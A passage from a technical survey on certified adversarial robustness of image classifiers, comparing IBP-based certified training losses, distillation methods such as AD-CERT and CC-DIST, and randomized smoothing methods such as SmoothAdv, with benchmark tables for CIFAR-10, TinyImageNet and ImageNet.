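P_T(x) gives the teacher's probabilities for the clean input, and P_S(x_adv) gives the student's for an input altered to fool the student. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The IBP term does not use the teacher.

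Melis and colleagues show that this gives the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. With an ordinary label, the student can always lower its loss by increasing its margin, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives 80% to "frog" and 10% to "cat", the student's ideal margin between them is ln 8, or about 2.1. They suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

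AD-CERT is not an expressive loss, because its first term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss. That term can penalize a student for being more confident than its teacher even when the student's worst-case loss is low. It also does not penalize a student for copying its teacher's mistakes. As with the other methods, only the verifier's result counts as a certificate.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher was the PGD-trained CNN7 from CTBENCH, which had a certified accuracy of about 0%. That figure is plausible because De Palma reported 1.2% certified accuracy for a similar teacher on 500 images. The student reached 79.21% clean accuracy, 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.08% certified accuracy. Certifying the student took about three days on part of one GPU.

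The student's certified accuracy was also slightly higher than CC-DIST's 64.60%, the best earlier result for a ReLU network. At 8/255, AD-CERT's clean accuracy was 53.69%, nearly 20 points below its teacher's, and its certified accuracy was 35.84%. On TinyImageNet, it reached 40.06% clean and 28.19% certified accuracy.

As usual, certified accuracy on TinyImageNet rose at first and then dropped sharply as α decreased from 0.05 to 0.0005, while clean accuracy kept rising.

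To see what the teacher contributes, Melis and colleagues also removed the IBP term. A student trained to match its teacher only on clean CIFAR-10 images had 30.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, compared with 72.41% for the teacher. A student whose predictions on attacked images were trained to match the teacher's predictions on the clean versions had 73.62%. The student therefore has to be trained on attacked images to become as robust as its teacher.

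### Comparing the two methods directly

Published results for AD-CERT and CC-DIST come from different code, teachers and verifiers. Melis and colleagues therefore ran both methods in one library, with the same teacher, settings and verifier. The last column shows the certified accuracy that De Palma obtained for CC-DIST in the original setup.

| Dataset and radius | AD-CERT, clean | CC-DIST, clean | AD-CERT, certified | CC-DIST, certified | CC-DIST, original |
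|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 81.04% | 65.20% | 59.80% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49% | 54.32% | 35.60% | 34.55% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38% | 43.79% | 27.68% | 23.57% | 27.88% |

AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy in every row, by up to 5.40 points, and CC-DIST has higher clean accuracy. But both methods were run with settings chosen for AD-CERT, apart from one value on TinyImageNet. When CC-DIST's results come from its original setup instead, AD-CERT's lead at 2/255 falls from 5.40 points to 0.60, and CC-DIST is slightly ahead on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning of CC-DIST and its teacher could narrow the gap.

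At 2/255, CC-DIST had lower certified accuracy than AD-CERT but higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%), so the lower certified accuracy doesn't mean that its network was less robust. The network was harder to verify, which a larger α might have corrected while reducing clean accuracy somewhat. Comparing the methods at a single α can't show whether one did better because of its loss or because that α suited it better.

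The evidence is stronger at 8/255, where Melis and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds. Certified accuracy averaged 35.78% for AD-CERT and 34.68% for CC-DIST, with little variation. AD-CERT also scored higher with each of four teachers, by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

In De Palma's earlier experiments, by contrast, distilling scores instead of features lowered certified accuracy at 2/255 from 64.60% to 63.65%. However, that score-distillation loss compared the teacher with a mixture of the student's attacked scores and its IBP bounds, whereas AD-CERT compares the teacher with the student's attacked predictions alone. The two results may therefore differ because of where the bounds enter the loss, rather than whether the student copies predictions or features.

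## Benchmark comparisons of clean, adversarial and certified training losses

The combined objectives above pair provable bounds with an attack. Gowal and colleagues had originally paired IBP with something cheaper, the ordinary loss on clean inputs:

κ·L(f(x), t) + (1 − κ)·L_IBP

κ was lowered gradually during training. Replacing x with x_adv in the first term turns the loss into the MTL-IBP loss with α = 1 − κ, so the two loss formulas differ only in the first term's input.

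The two-neuron network from earlier suggests why the choice could matter. Its margin is 5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−2, 2]. At the clean input (0, 0), the margin is 5 and the cross-entropy loss falls at a rate of 0.007 as the margin grows. At the attacked input (2, 2), the margin is 1 and the rate is 0.27, which is 40 times as high. Once a network classifies the clean input confidently, a clean term therefore barely changes the weights, and nearly all the training signal for robustness has to come from the bounds. An adversarial term continues to affect the weights as long as the attack can shrink the margin.

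A clean loss term needs less computation than an adversarial one. Mao and colleagues estimate that IBP training takes about twice as much computation per batch as ordinary training, while MTL-IBP with an M-step attack takes about M + 2 times as much.

### CTBENCH: one codebase for every method

Before CTBENCH, most papers on certified training compared their own networks with numbers copied from other papers, although the verifiers, time limits and training schedules differed. Many also reported the best of three random seeds. Mao and colleagues put the main methods in one library, trained the same architecture (CNN7) with each, and tuned each method's settings by grid search. They used one fixed seed and gave the MN-BaB verifier 1,000 seconds per image. The training loss always has the form

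(1 − w)·L(f(x), t) + w·L_rob + regularisation

where L_rob is the method's own loss and w is 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1. The table lists clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and the tighter CROWN bounds for the output.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
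| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 28.64% / 21.58% |
| STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP certifies 8.42 percentage points more of the test set than IBP. At 8/255, it certifies only 0.13 points more. Over three seeds, certified accuracy at 8/255 averaged 34.99% for IBP and 35.23% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18, so the difference could easily be chance. Clean accuracy at 8/255 is almost 6 points higher with MTL-IBP, a gain much larger than the variation between seeds.

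However, these rows don't compare clean terms with adversarial ones. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the grid search chose w = 1 in every setting, which removes the clean loss, so the IBP row shows only a verified loss.

The best settings found in the search included a clean loss term for several methods that already used an attack. Mao and colleagues were surprised to find that, at small radii, setting w below 1 could improve both clean and certified accuracy by a large margin. For MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, the best settings were w = 0.7 and α = 0.05, which gave the clean loss 30% of the weight, the adversarial loss 66.5% and the IBP loss 3.5%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the corresponding weights were 10%, 89.1% and 0.9%.

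The advantage of the attack-based methods at 2/255 also depends on branch and bound. Mao and colleagues certified the same CIFAR-10 networks with two faster verifiers:

| Training loss | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

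The ranking reverses completely, so anyone who has to certify inputs quickly, for example while a system is running, would be better off with the network trained on IBP alone. Part of the reason is that the MTL-IBP network has more unstable neurons. Sampling the perturbation sets and computing IBP bounds gave a range of 1.53% to 3.42% for its share of unstable neurons, compared with 0.97% to 1.26% for the IBP network.

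The choice of loss affects certification for a minority of images. At 2/255, the verifier certified 4,311 of the 10,000 test images for all six networks in the first table and 2,350 for none of them, so the training method made a difference for the other 3,339. At 8/255, it made a difference for 2,526 images, and the verifier certified 5,206 for none of the networks. That last number would have been only about 766 if the six networks had failed independently, so some images seem to be hard to certify under any of these methods.

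### Tuning for clean and certified accuracy together

Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated clean accuracy as secondary, which can hide a method that does well at a different balance of the two. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks they found that no other beat on one measure without doing worse on the other.

The search used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. Each method got three runs of 100 trials per benchmark. Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so the search scored networks with fast incomplete verifiers. α,β-CROWN then verified a selection from the resulting front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the search could set the clean weight κ between 0 and 1, whereas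 CTBENCH had allowed at most 0.3. For SABR and MTL-IBP, it also tuned the attack.

The table gives clean and certified accuracy for three CIFAR-10 networks from each front.

| Radius and training loss | Highest clean accuracy | Middle of the front | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, IBP and clean | 75.26% / 54.29% | 71.40% / 55.54% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| 2/255, CROWN-IBP and clean | 79.49% / 54.13% | 77.69% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
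| 2/255, SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 81.96% / 64.11% | 79.90% / 64.49% |
| 2/255, MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 79.10% / 64.61% |
| 8/255, IBP and clean | 62.20% / 28.33% | 56.87% / 32.83% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| 8/255, CROWN-IBP and clean | 61.43% / 28.72% | 55.11% / 33.77% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
| 8/255, SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 58.12% / 31.55% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 55.03% / 34.72% | 51.87% / 35.74% |

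At 2/255, methods with an adversarial term clearly outperform those without one. All three IBP networks have lower clean and certified accuracy than any of the three MTL-IBP networks. CROWN-IBP with a clean term can reach 79.49% clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy is then about 10 points below that of an MTL-IBP network with similar clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the best certified accuracy was also higher for MTL-IBP (30.67%) than for CROWN-IBP (22.20%) or IBP (21.82%).

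The search probably underestimated the adversarial methods at 2/255, because fast verifiers miss much of what branch and bound can prove about networks trained with them. Across the ten MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues verified fully, the rank correlation between the fast and complete results was only 0.33.

At 8/255, the best method depends on how a user weighs clean accuracy against certified accuracy. The IBP and CROWN-IBP networks with the highest clean accuracy beat SABR's by 2 to 3 points, at nearly the same certified accuracy. Further along the front, toward higher certified accuracy, MTL-IBP does better than IBP, with 58.82% clean accuracy against 56.87% for about the same certified accuracy. The highest certified accuracies of IBP and MTL-IBP are 0.39 points apart. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant and describe the gaps between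 methods at this radius as relatively modest.

The weights chosen by the search are consistent with the two-neuron example. The final value of κ is a fraction of its starting value, and the published tables appear to list that fraction, since some of the listed final values exceed the starting ones. On that reading, the three IBP networks at 2/255 ended training with 89%, 51% and 18% of the weight on the clean loss. The verified loss therefore had at least 11% of the weight in these networks, compared with only 0.1% to 0.2% in the MTL-IBP networks. This is probably because training on attacks already makes the MTL-IBP networks robust, so the verified loss only has to make that robustness provable, whereas with a clean loss it has to make the network robust as well. At 8/255, where proofs are harder, the MTL-IBP networks had 22% to 50% of the weight on the verified loss.

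### How much of the difference comes from tuning

Better settings also helped the older methods. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy rose from 67.60% in CTBENCH to 76.33%, and its certified accuracy rose from 57.11% to 60.94%. Kaulen and colleagues found that κ was among the most important settings for CROWN-IBP on every benchmark, and they argue that researchers should not have abandoned the gradual shift from clean to verified loss. The optimiser, schedule length and training radius changed at the same time, so the whole improvement can't be credited to the clean term.

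On TinyImageNet, tuning improved certified accuracy more than a recent change of method did. Tuning raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy from 27.73% in CTBENCH to 30.67%, with 39.75% clean accuracy. AD-CERT, which replaces MTL-IBP's adversarial loss with a robust teacher's predictions, had reached 28.19% certified and 40.06% clean accuracy. Nobody has yet tuned AD-CERT with the same search, so it might improve as well.

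All of these figures are probably too high because the methods were tuned on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments to allow comparison with earlier work, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. The new fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images. If the networks also trained on fewer images in the repeat, that could explain some of the drop.

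Chance also affects which configurations reach the front. The search trained each configuration only once, and when Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected ones with three seeds, some no longer belonged on the front. Repeating every trial would have taken too much compute. One TinyImageNet search for MTL-IBP took 1,577 hours, and verifying MTL-IBP's CIFAR-10 front at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. Cutting the verifier's limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the verification time to 208 hours and left the front essentially the same.

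### Differences other than the choice of input

Even IBP and MTL-IBP differ in more than whether one loss term uses clean or adversarial inputs. In the searches by Kaulen and colleagues, the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 were trained on attacks with about twice the normal radius, and a clean term has no attack radius to tune. The library also computed batch normalisation statistics differently for the two methods. These differences are unlikely to explain all of the large gap at 2/255, but they could explain some of it. At 8/255, where the gaps are a point or two, they could matter as much as the choice of input.

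Melis and colleagues run a narrower test with their variant of AD-CERT, RSLAD-CERT, which makes the student match the teacher's predictions on clean inputs as well as attacked ones. The IBP term, teacher and verifier stay the same.

| Dataset and radius | AD-CERT, clean | RSLAD-CERT, clean | AD-CERT, certified | RSLAD-CERT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 79.87% | 65.20% | 64.36% |
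| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49% | 53.95% | 35.60% | 35.19% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38% | 41.39% | 27.68% | 27.14% |

The clean term lowered certified accuracy by an average of 0.6 points and raised clean accuracy by 0.38 points. The direction is the same on all three benchmarks, but changes this small could come from the random seed. The TinyImageNet networks were already trained with 30% of the loss weight on the ordinary clean loss, so a second clean term may have been redundant. Both variants include attacked inputs, so the test doesn't measure the effect of a clean term alone.

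De Palma found that the choice made little difference for feature distillation at 2/255, where CC-DIST performed competitively when it compared student and teacher features only on clean inputs. The rest of its loss still contained an attack and IBP bounds, so this result also concerns a clean term added to an adversarial one.

Almost all of these comparisons use CNN7 on two or three small-image datasets. Kaulen and colleagues also tried shallower, deeper, narrower and wider versions, but only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The wide version did very well, although others also contributed to the combined front. All five are plain convolutional networks, far smaller than modern image models.

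The results also cover only ℓ∞ perturbations, because IBP works with boxes. The smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius ε has corners ε√d from its center, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image that distance is about 55ε, so IBP would have to account for perturbations up to about 55 times as large as any the attacker can make. Mao and colleagues know of no deterministic certified training method that scales to other norms.

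### What certified training costs in empirical robustness

The verifier could hardly certify the networks trained with PGD and EDAC, but many applications only need resistance to known attacks. The next table compares the most robust adversarially trained network in CTBENCH with the most robust one from certified training, and with IBP. Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack.

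| Dataset and radius | Adversarial training | Best certified training | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% / 98.97% (PGD) | 99.16% / 98.58% (TAPS) | 98.87% / 98.27% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.51% / 95.02% (EDAC) | 98.56% / 94.66% (TAPS) | 98.54% / 94.30% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 89.18% / 72.42% (EDAC) | 78.82% / 67.69% (MTL-IBP) | 67.49% / 56.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.95% / 42.48% (EDAC) | 52.71% / 36.11% (SABR) | 48.51% / 35.48% |
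| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.79% / 33.16% (EDAC) | 35.97% / 28.49% (MTL-IBP) | 26.77% / 19.84% |

On MNIST, the best certified training loses less than half a point of accuracy under attack and less than one point of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, it loses between 4 and 7 points under attack and between 10 and 27 points of clean accuracy. The adversarial term recovers most of what IBP loses at 2/255, but little of it at 8/255. Mao and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack and the others with PGD plus a branch-and-bound attack, a combination they judge slightly stronger on those networks.

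Mao and colleagues also report that certified training beat plain PGD training in two settings, by 94.66% to 93.83% on MNIST at 0.3 and by 36.11% to 35.93% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 lead of 0.18 points means little, because the PGD result looks low. De Palma's teacher network, trained with ten-step PGD on the same architecture, reached 41.62% under AutoAttack.

Networks trained with more attack steps have a lower IBP loss. De Palma and colleagues therefore tuned certified training for accuracy under attack, to see whether lowering the IBP loss directly would also make networks more robust.

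Adding IBP bounds to FGSM training, through either Exp-IBP or MTL-IBP, prevented catastrophic overfitting in a PreActResNet18 (an 18-layer network with skip connections) trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. With FGSM alone, robustness to multi-step attacks collapsed about halfway through training at 8/255 and was gone by the third epoch at 24/255. Exp-IBP prevented the collapses only by forcing the IBP loss very low, which made it less robust than MTL-IBP at 8/255, though it was more robust at 24/255.

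With N-FGSM, the stronger single-step attack, both losses gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack at 24/255 than five-step PGD, and took less time. The same settings greatly reduced robustness at 12/255, where N-FGSM worked well alone. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, adding the MTL-IBP term caused a collapse at 12/255 that did not occur with N-FGSM alone. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the network's depth. IBP bounds on PreActResNet18 start out so wide that its initial IBP loss is more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallower networks, which makes the MTL-IBP loss extremely sensitive to α.

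They also propose ForwAbs, a cheaper penalty on the width of the bounds. It ignores the ReLUs and multiplies the input widths by the absolute weights of each layer:

δ₁ = 2ε|W₁|**1**, then δ_k = |W_k|δ_(k−1)

Here **1** is a vector of ones, and the training loss is the adversarial loss plus λ times the sum of the final widths. For the earlier network y = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x in [−2, 2], ForwAbs gives each hidden neuron a width of 4 and the output a width of 8. IBP gives an output width of 4, because it accounts for the ReLUs cutting off the negative half, and the true width is 0. ForwAbs is looser than IBP, but it needs one extra pass through the network instead of two. It too prevented the collapses on CIFAR-10.

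Certified training performed best with CNN7 and a 160-epoch schedule. The table shows average accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs, with settings tuned for robustness.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
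| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

Pure IBP, which trains without attacks, has the highest accuracy under attack at 16/255 and 24/255 among these methods. At 16/255, its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of ten-step PGD, so only its lead at 24/255 is clear. Nearly all of this robustness is provable, since IBP bounds alone certified 16.56% of the test images at 24/255. IBP certified no images for the PGD networks.

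The accuracies at these radii are very low, though. A classifier that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would be right on 10% of them under any attack, and 16.73% is less than 7 points better. Tuning for robustness alone also reduced clean accuracy considerably. At 8/255, the most common radius for CIFAR-10, IBP was more than 10 points behind ten-step PGD, and the best Exp-IBP network reached 38.44% only with a bound term so weak that IBP could certify none of its test images.

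On CIFAR-100, both PGD versions beat every method that used bounds. De Palma and colleagues think this is because having 100 classes instead of 10 worsens the trade-off between empirical and certified robustness. Generating the training attacks with five-step PGD instead of N-FGSM raised Exp-IBP to 16.45% on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 but did not help on CIFAR-100.

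## Adversarial training for randomized smoothing

IBP and branch and bound rely on bounds on a network's activations, and adversarial training leaves those bounds loose. Randomized smoothing certifies a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, so it doesn't need these bounds. The proof is equally difficult for any weights, so any robustness that adversarial training adds to the vote should directly improve the certificates. On image benchmarks it mostly does, although the gain is smaller than early results suggested.

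### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise δ, with standard deviation σ, shifts every pixel:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + δ) = c)

Suppose f returns the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

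R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 gives R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and p_A = 0.99 gives R = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. For scale, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3/255, or a single value by half its range.

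*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that, for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the input moves.

1. Moving x by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ.
2. The same move raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ.
3. The runner-up can therefore catch up only if 2r/σ is at least Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), which means that r is at least R.

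The worst case is a base classifier with a flat boundary. If x lies at distance d from the boundary between two classes, then p_A = Φ(d/σ), and the formula gives R = d, the exact distance. No larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone.

### Sampling and the chance of a false certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the certifier estimates it. The standard procedure uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often f returns that class. From this count, the certifier computes a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001. *Position* (2025) also includes an upper bound on p_B in the formula. Most experiments use only the lower bound, with R = σΦ⁻¹(lower bound on p_A), and the certifier abstains if the bound is below one half.

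The certified radius depends heavily on the number of samples. If 99% of 100,000 copies get the top class, the lower bound is 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.15, close to the ideal 1.16. With 99 of only 100 copies, the lower bound falls to 0.911 and the radius to 0.67. Even if all 100,000 copies get the top class, the radius is only about 3.8σ, so a classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25 can't certify a radius above 0.95.

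Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so at most ten false certificates are expected over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f, so users also have to run the vote at test time. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. Researchers usually certify a sample of 500 instead.

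### Training on noise alone

A network trained on clean images usually does badly on noisy ones, which keeps p_A low. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the images, with the same σ as in certification. This is the baseline for the methods that follow.

However, Pal and Sulam (2023) prove in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* that for some data, training with noise only raises the smoothed classifier's clean error. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line, with class 1 between −1 and 1 and class 0 everywhere else. Smoothing a perfect classifier with σ = 1 moves the boundaries of class 1 to ±0.93, because most noisy copies of an input near either edge fall in class 0. The best classifier for noisy training data already has its boundaries at ±0.93, and smoothing moves them to ±0.84. The share of class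 1 that the smoothed classifier gets wrong therefore rises from 7% to 16%.

Whether training with noise helps depends on how far apart the separate regions of a class lie, which Pal and Sulam call the interference distance. When the regions are far apart, each one shrinks as if it were alone, as in the example. When they are close, they affect each other after smoothing, and for some such distributions training with noise lowers the error. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that real images belong to the second group. They also suggest that choosing the training noise and the certification noise separately can improve results. The main theorems assume that training finds the best possible classifier, and they cover only clean error, which is a lower bound on the robust error but does not determine it.

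### SmoothAdv

SmoothAdv, the method of Salman and colleagues, attacks the smoothed classifier during training. Votes are no use for this, because a small change to the input usually changes none of them and the gradient is zero. The attack works on F, the probabilities that the base network outputs before it picks a class. One training step on an input x with label t goes as follows:

1. Draw m noise samples δ₁, …, δ_m.
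2. Average the probability of the true class over the noisy copies and take the loss −ln((1/m) Σ F(x′ + δᵢ)_t).
3. Move x′ by gradient steps that raise this loss, keeping it within an ℓ2 distance ε of x. Use the same m noise samples at every step, which seems to stabilise the attack.
4. Add those same noise samples to the final x′ and train the base network on the m noisy copies, all with label t.

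In step 2, SmoothAdv averages the probabilities over the noise samples before taking the loss. Cohen and colleagues had suggested averaging the losses instead, and found the resulting attacks ineffective. Suppose there are two classes and two noise samples. The true class gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 at the first candidate input, and 0.4 and 0.4 at the second. The average loss is 3.51 at the first and 0.92 at the second, so an attack that maximizes the average loss picks the first, where one of the two votes is still right. The loss of the average probability is 0.80 at the first and 0.92 at the second, so SmoothAdv picks the second, where both votes are wrong.

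One alternative to SmoothAdv is to run PGD on the base classifier and add noise only at certification. Another is to add noise during training, but only after the attack. Salman and colleagues compared both with SmoothAdv in an appendix, using two attack steps, one noise sample and the same choices of ε and σ. SmoothAdv certified noticeably more images than either at every radius. With a single noise sample, the average of the losses equals the loss of the average, so the distinction in step 2 can't explain this result. SmoothAdv still differs from the alternatives in that it attacks the noisy input and then trains on it with the same noise.

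Using more noise samples helps. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs at σ = 0.25 and ε = 1, going from one sample to eight raised clean accuracy from 64% to 73% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 53% to 56%. But computation grows with the number of samples times the number of attack steps. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used one noise sample and one or two steps, and training still took up to six days on four GPUs.

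### What SmoothAdv gained

Each entry in the table is the highest certified accuracy that any network of that type reached at that radius.

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise alone | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| ImageNet, noise alone | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 56% | 45% | 38% | 28% |

Clean accuracy fell only slightly at the smaller radii. The ImageNet network that certified 56% had 65% clean accuracy, compared with 67% for the baseline. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, one SmoothAdv network had 74% clean accuracy and certified 57% at radius 0.5, while the network trained on noise alone had 75% clean accuracy and certified 43%. SmoothAdv also reduced how often the certifier abstained, from 15.2% with noise alone to 3.3% for the best CIFAR-10 networks at radius 0.5.

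It was often unclear whether training methods for the deterministic verifiers made a network more robust or only easier to verify, but the evidence that SmoothAdv training improves robustness is clearer. When Salman and colleagues used SmoothAdv to attack the noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, those classifiers' accuracy was lower than the certified accuracy of the classifiers trained with SmoothAdv. Better proofs for the noise-trained classifiers could not have closed that gap, because the attacks had already made them misclassify too many inputs.

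The size of the gain is less certain. Salman and colleagues tried hundreds of settings on CIFAR-10 and used the test set to pick the best one for each radius, while the baseline came from four networks. The ImageNet figures are based on 500 images, so the 7-point lead at radius 0.5 amounts to about 35 images.

A larger noise level σ allows certification at larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones, and a larger attack radius ε has a similar effect. In one set of runs at σ = 0.5, raising ε from 0.25 to 2 cut clean accuracy from 62% to 49% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.75 from 10% to 23%. Extra data mostly helped at small radii. Pre-training on downsampled ImageNet raised CIFAR-10 certified accuracy from 73% to 80% at radius 0.25, but only from 18% to 19% at radius 2.0.

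Smoothing certificates also apply to ℓ∞ attacks, because an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.435 contains every change of up to 2/255 per value of a CIFAR-10 image. The best classifier from Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images at 2/255 this way, with 86.2% clean accuracy. Seven years later, AD-CERT, the best of the combined objectives at that radius, certified 65.08% with 79.21% clean accuracy. The comparison somewhat favors smoothing, because its guarantee is probabilistic, its network is much deeper, and the candidates included networks trained on extra data. At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74, and SmoothAdv certifies only about a quarter of the images, compared with 35.84% for AD-CERT.

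### Rivals of SmoothAdv

Later methods use smoothing's direct link between confidence and certified radius. MACER (2020) trains without attacks, adding a loss term to increase a smooth approximation of the certified radius. Consistency regularisation (2020) penalises the network when its predictions vary across noisy copies of an input.

*SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) returns to attacks but uses them for a different purpose. It reports that smoothed classifiers can be more confident near an image than on it. On CIFAR-10 test images, the classifier's average confidence in the true class was 66% before any attack, while its confidence in the strongest wrong class was 82% after an attack of radius 5. Points that are confidently misclassified have large certified radii of their own, which reduces the certified radius of the nearby image.

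SmoothMix therefore lets the attack run without a fixed limit, to a point x̃, and trains on mixtures of the two inputs:

x_mix = (1 − λ)x + λx̃, with target (1 − λ)F̂(x) + λ/C

F̂(x) is the averaged prediction at x, C is the number of classes, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1/2. The network should be less confident the closer a mixture is to x̃. SmoothAdv would instead train it to predict the original label, which makes little sense once the attack has changed what the image shows.

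*Confidence-Aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2023) introduced CAT-RS, which treats easy and hard images differently. For each image, it draws M noisy copies, usually four, and measures the share p̂ that the network classifies correctly. It then draws a number K from a binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂, and trains only on the K copies with the lowest loss (at least one). If K equals M, it adds a second loss, for which an attack shifts each noise sample separately and only the highest resulting loss counts. With four copies, an image always gets the second loss if the network classifies all of them correctly, but only about 6% of the time if it classifies two correctly, so training rarely pushes the network to become more robust on hard images.

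Jeong and colleagues compared all of these on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and certification procedure. The table shows clean accuracy, certified accuracy at three radii and the average certified radius, all at σ = 0.5.

| Training | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 3.9% | 0.525 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 12.9% | 0.684 |
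| MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 12.6% | 0.691 |
| Consistency | 64.3% | 50.6% | 36.2% | 16.1% | 0.720 |
| SmoothMix | 61.8% | 49.5% | 37.2% | 19.8% | 0.737 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 0.757 |

At radius 0.5, the five special methods are within 1.1 points of each other. At large radii, the later methods certify more, in most cases with slightly lower clean accuracy. The ranking also changes with the noise level. At σ = 1, SmoothAdv has a higher average radius (0.790) than MACER, consistency regularisation and SmoothMix, and only CAT-RS (0.815) beats it. On ImageNet at σ = 1, CAT-RS again has a higher average radius than SmoothAdv (1.071 against 1.040) and keeps the 44% clean accuracy of noise training, while SmoothAdv drops to 40%.

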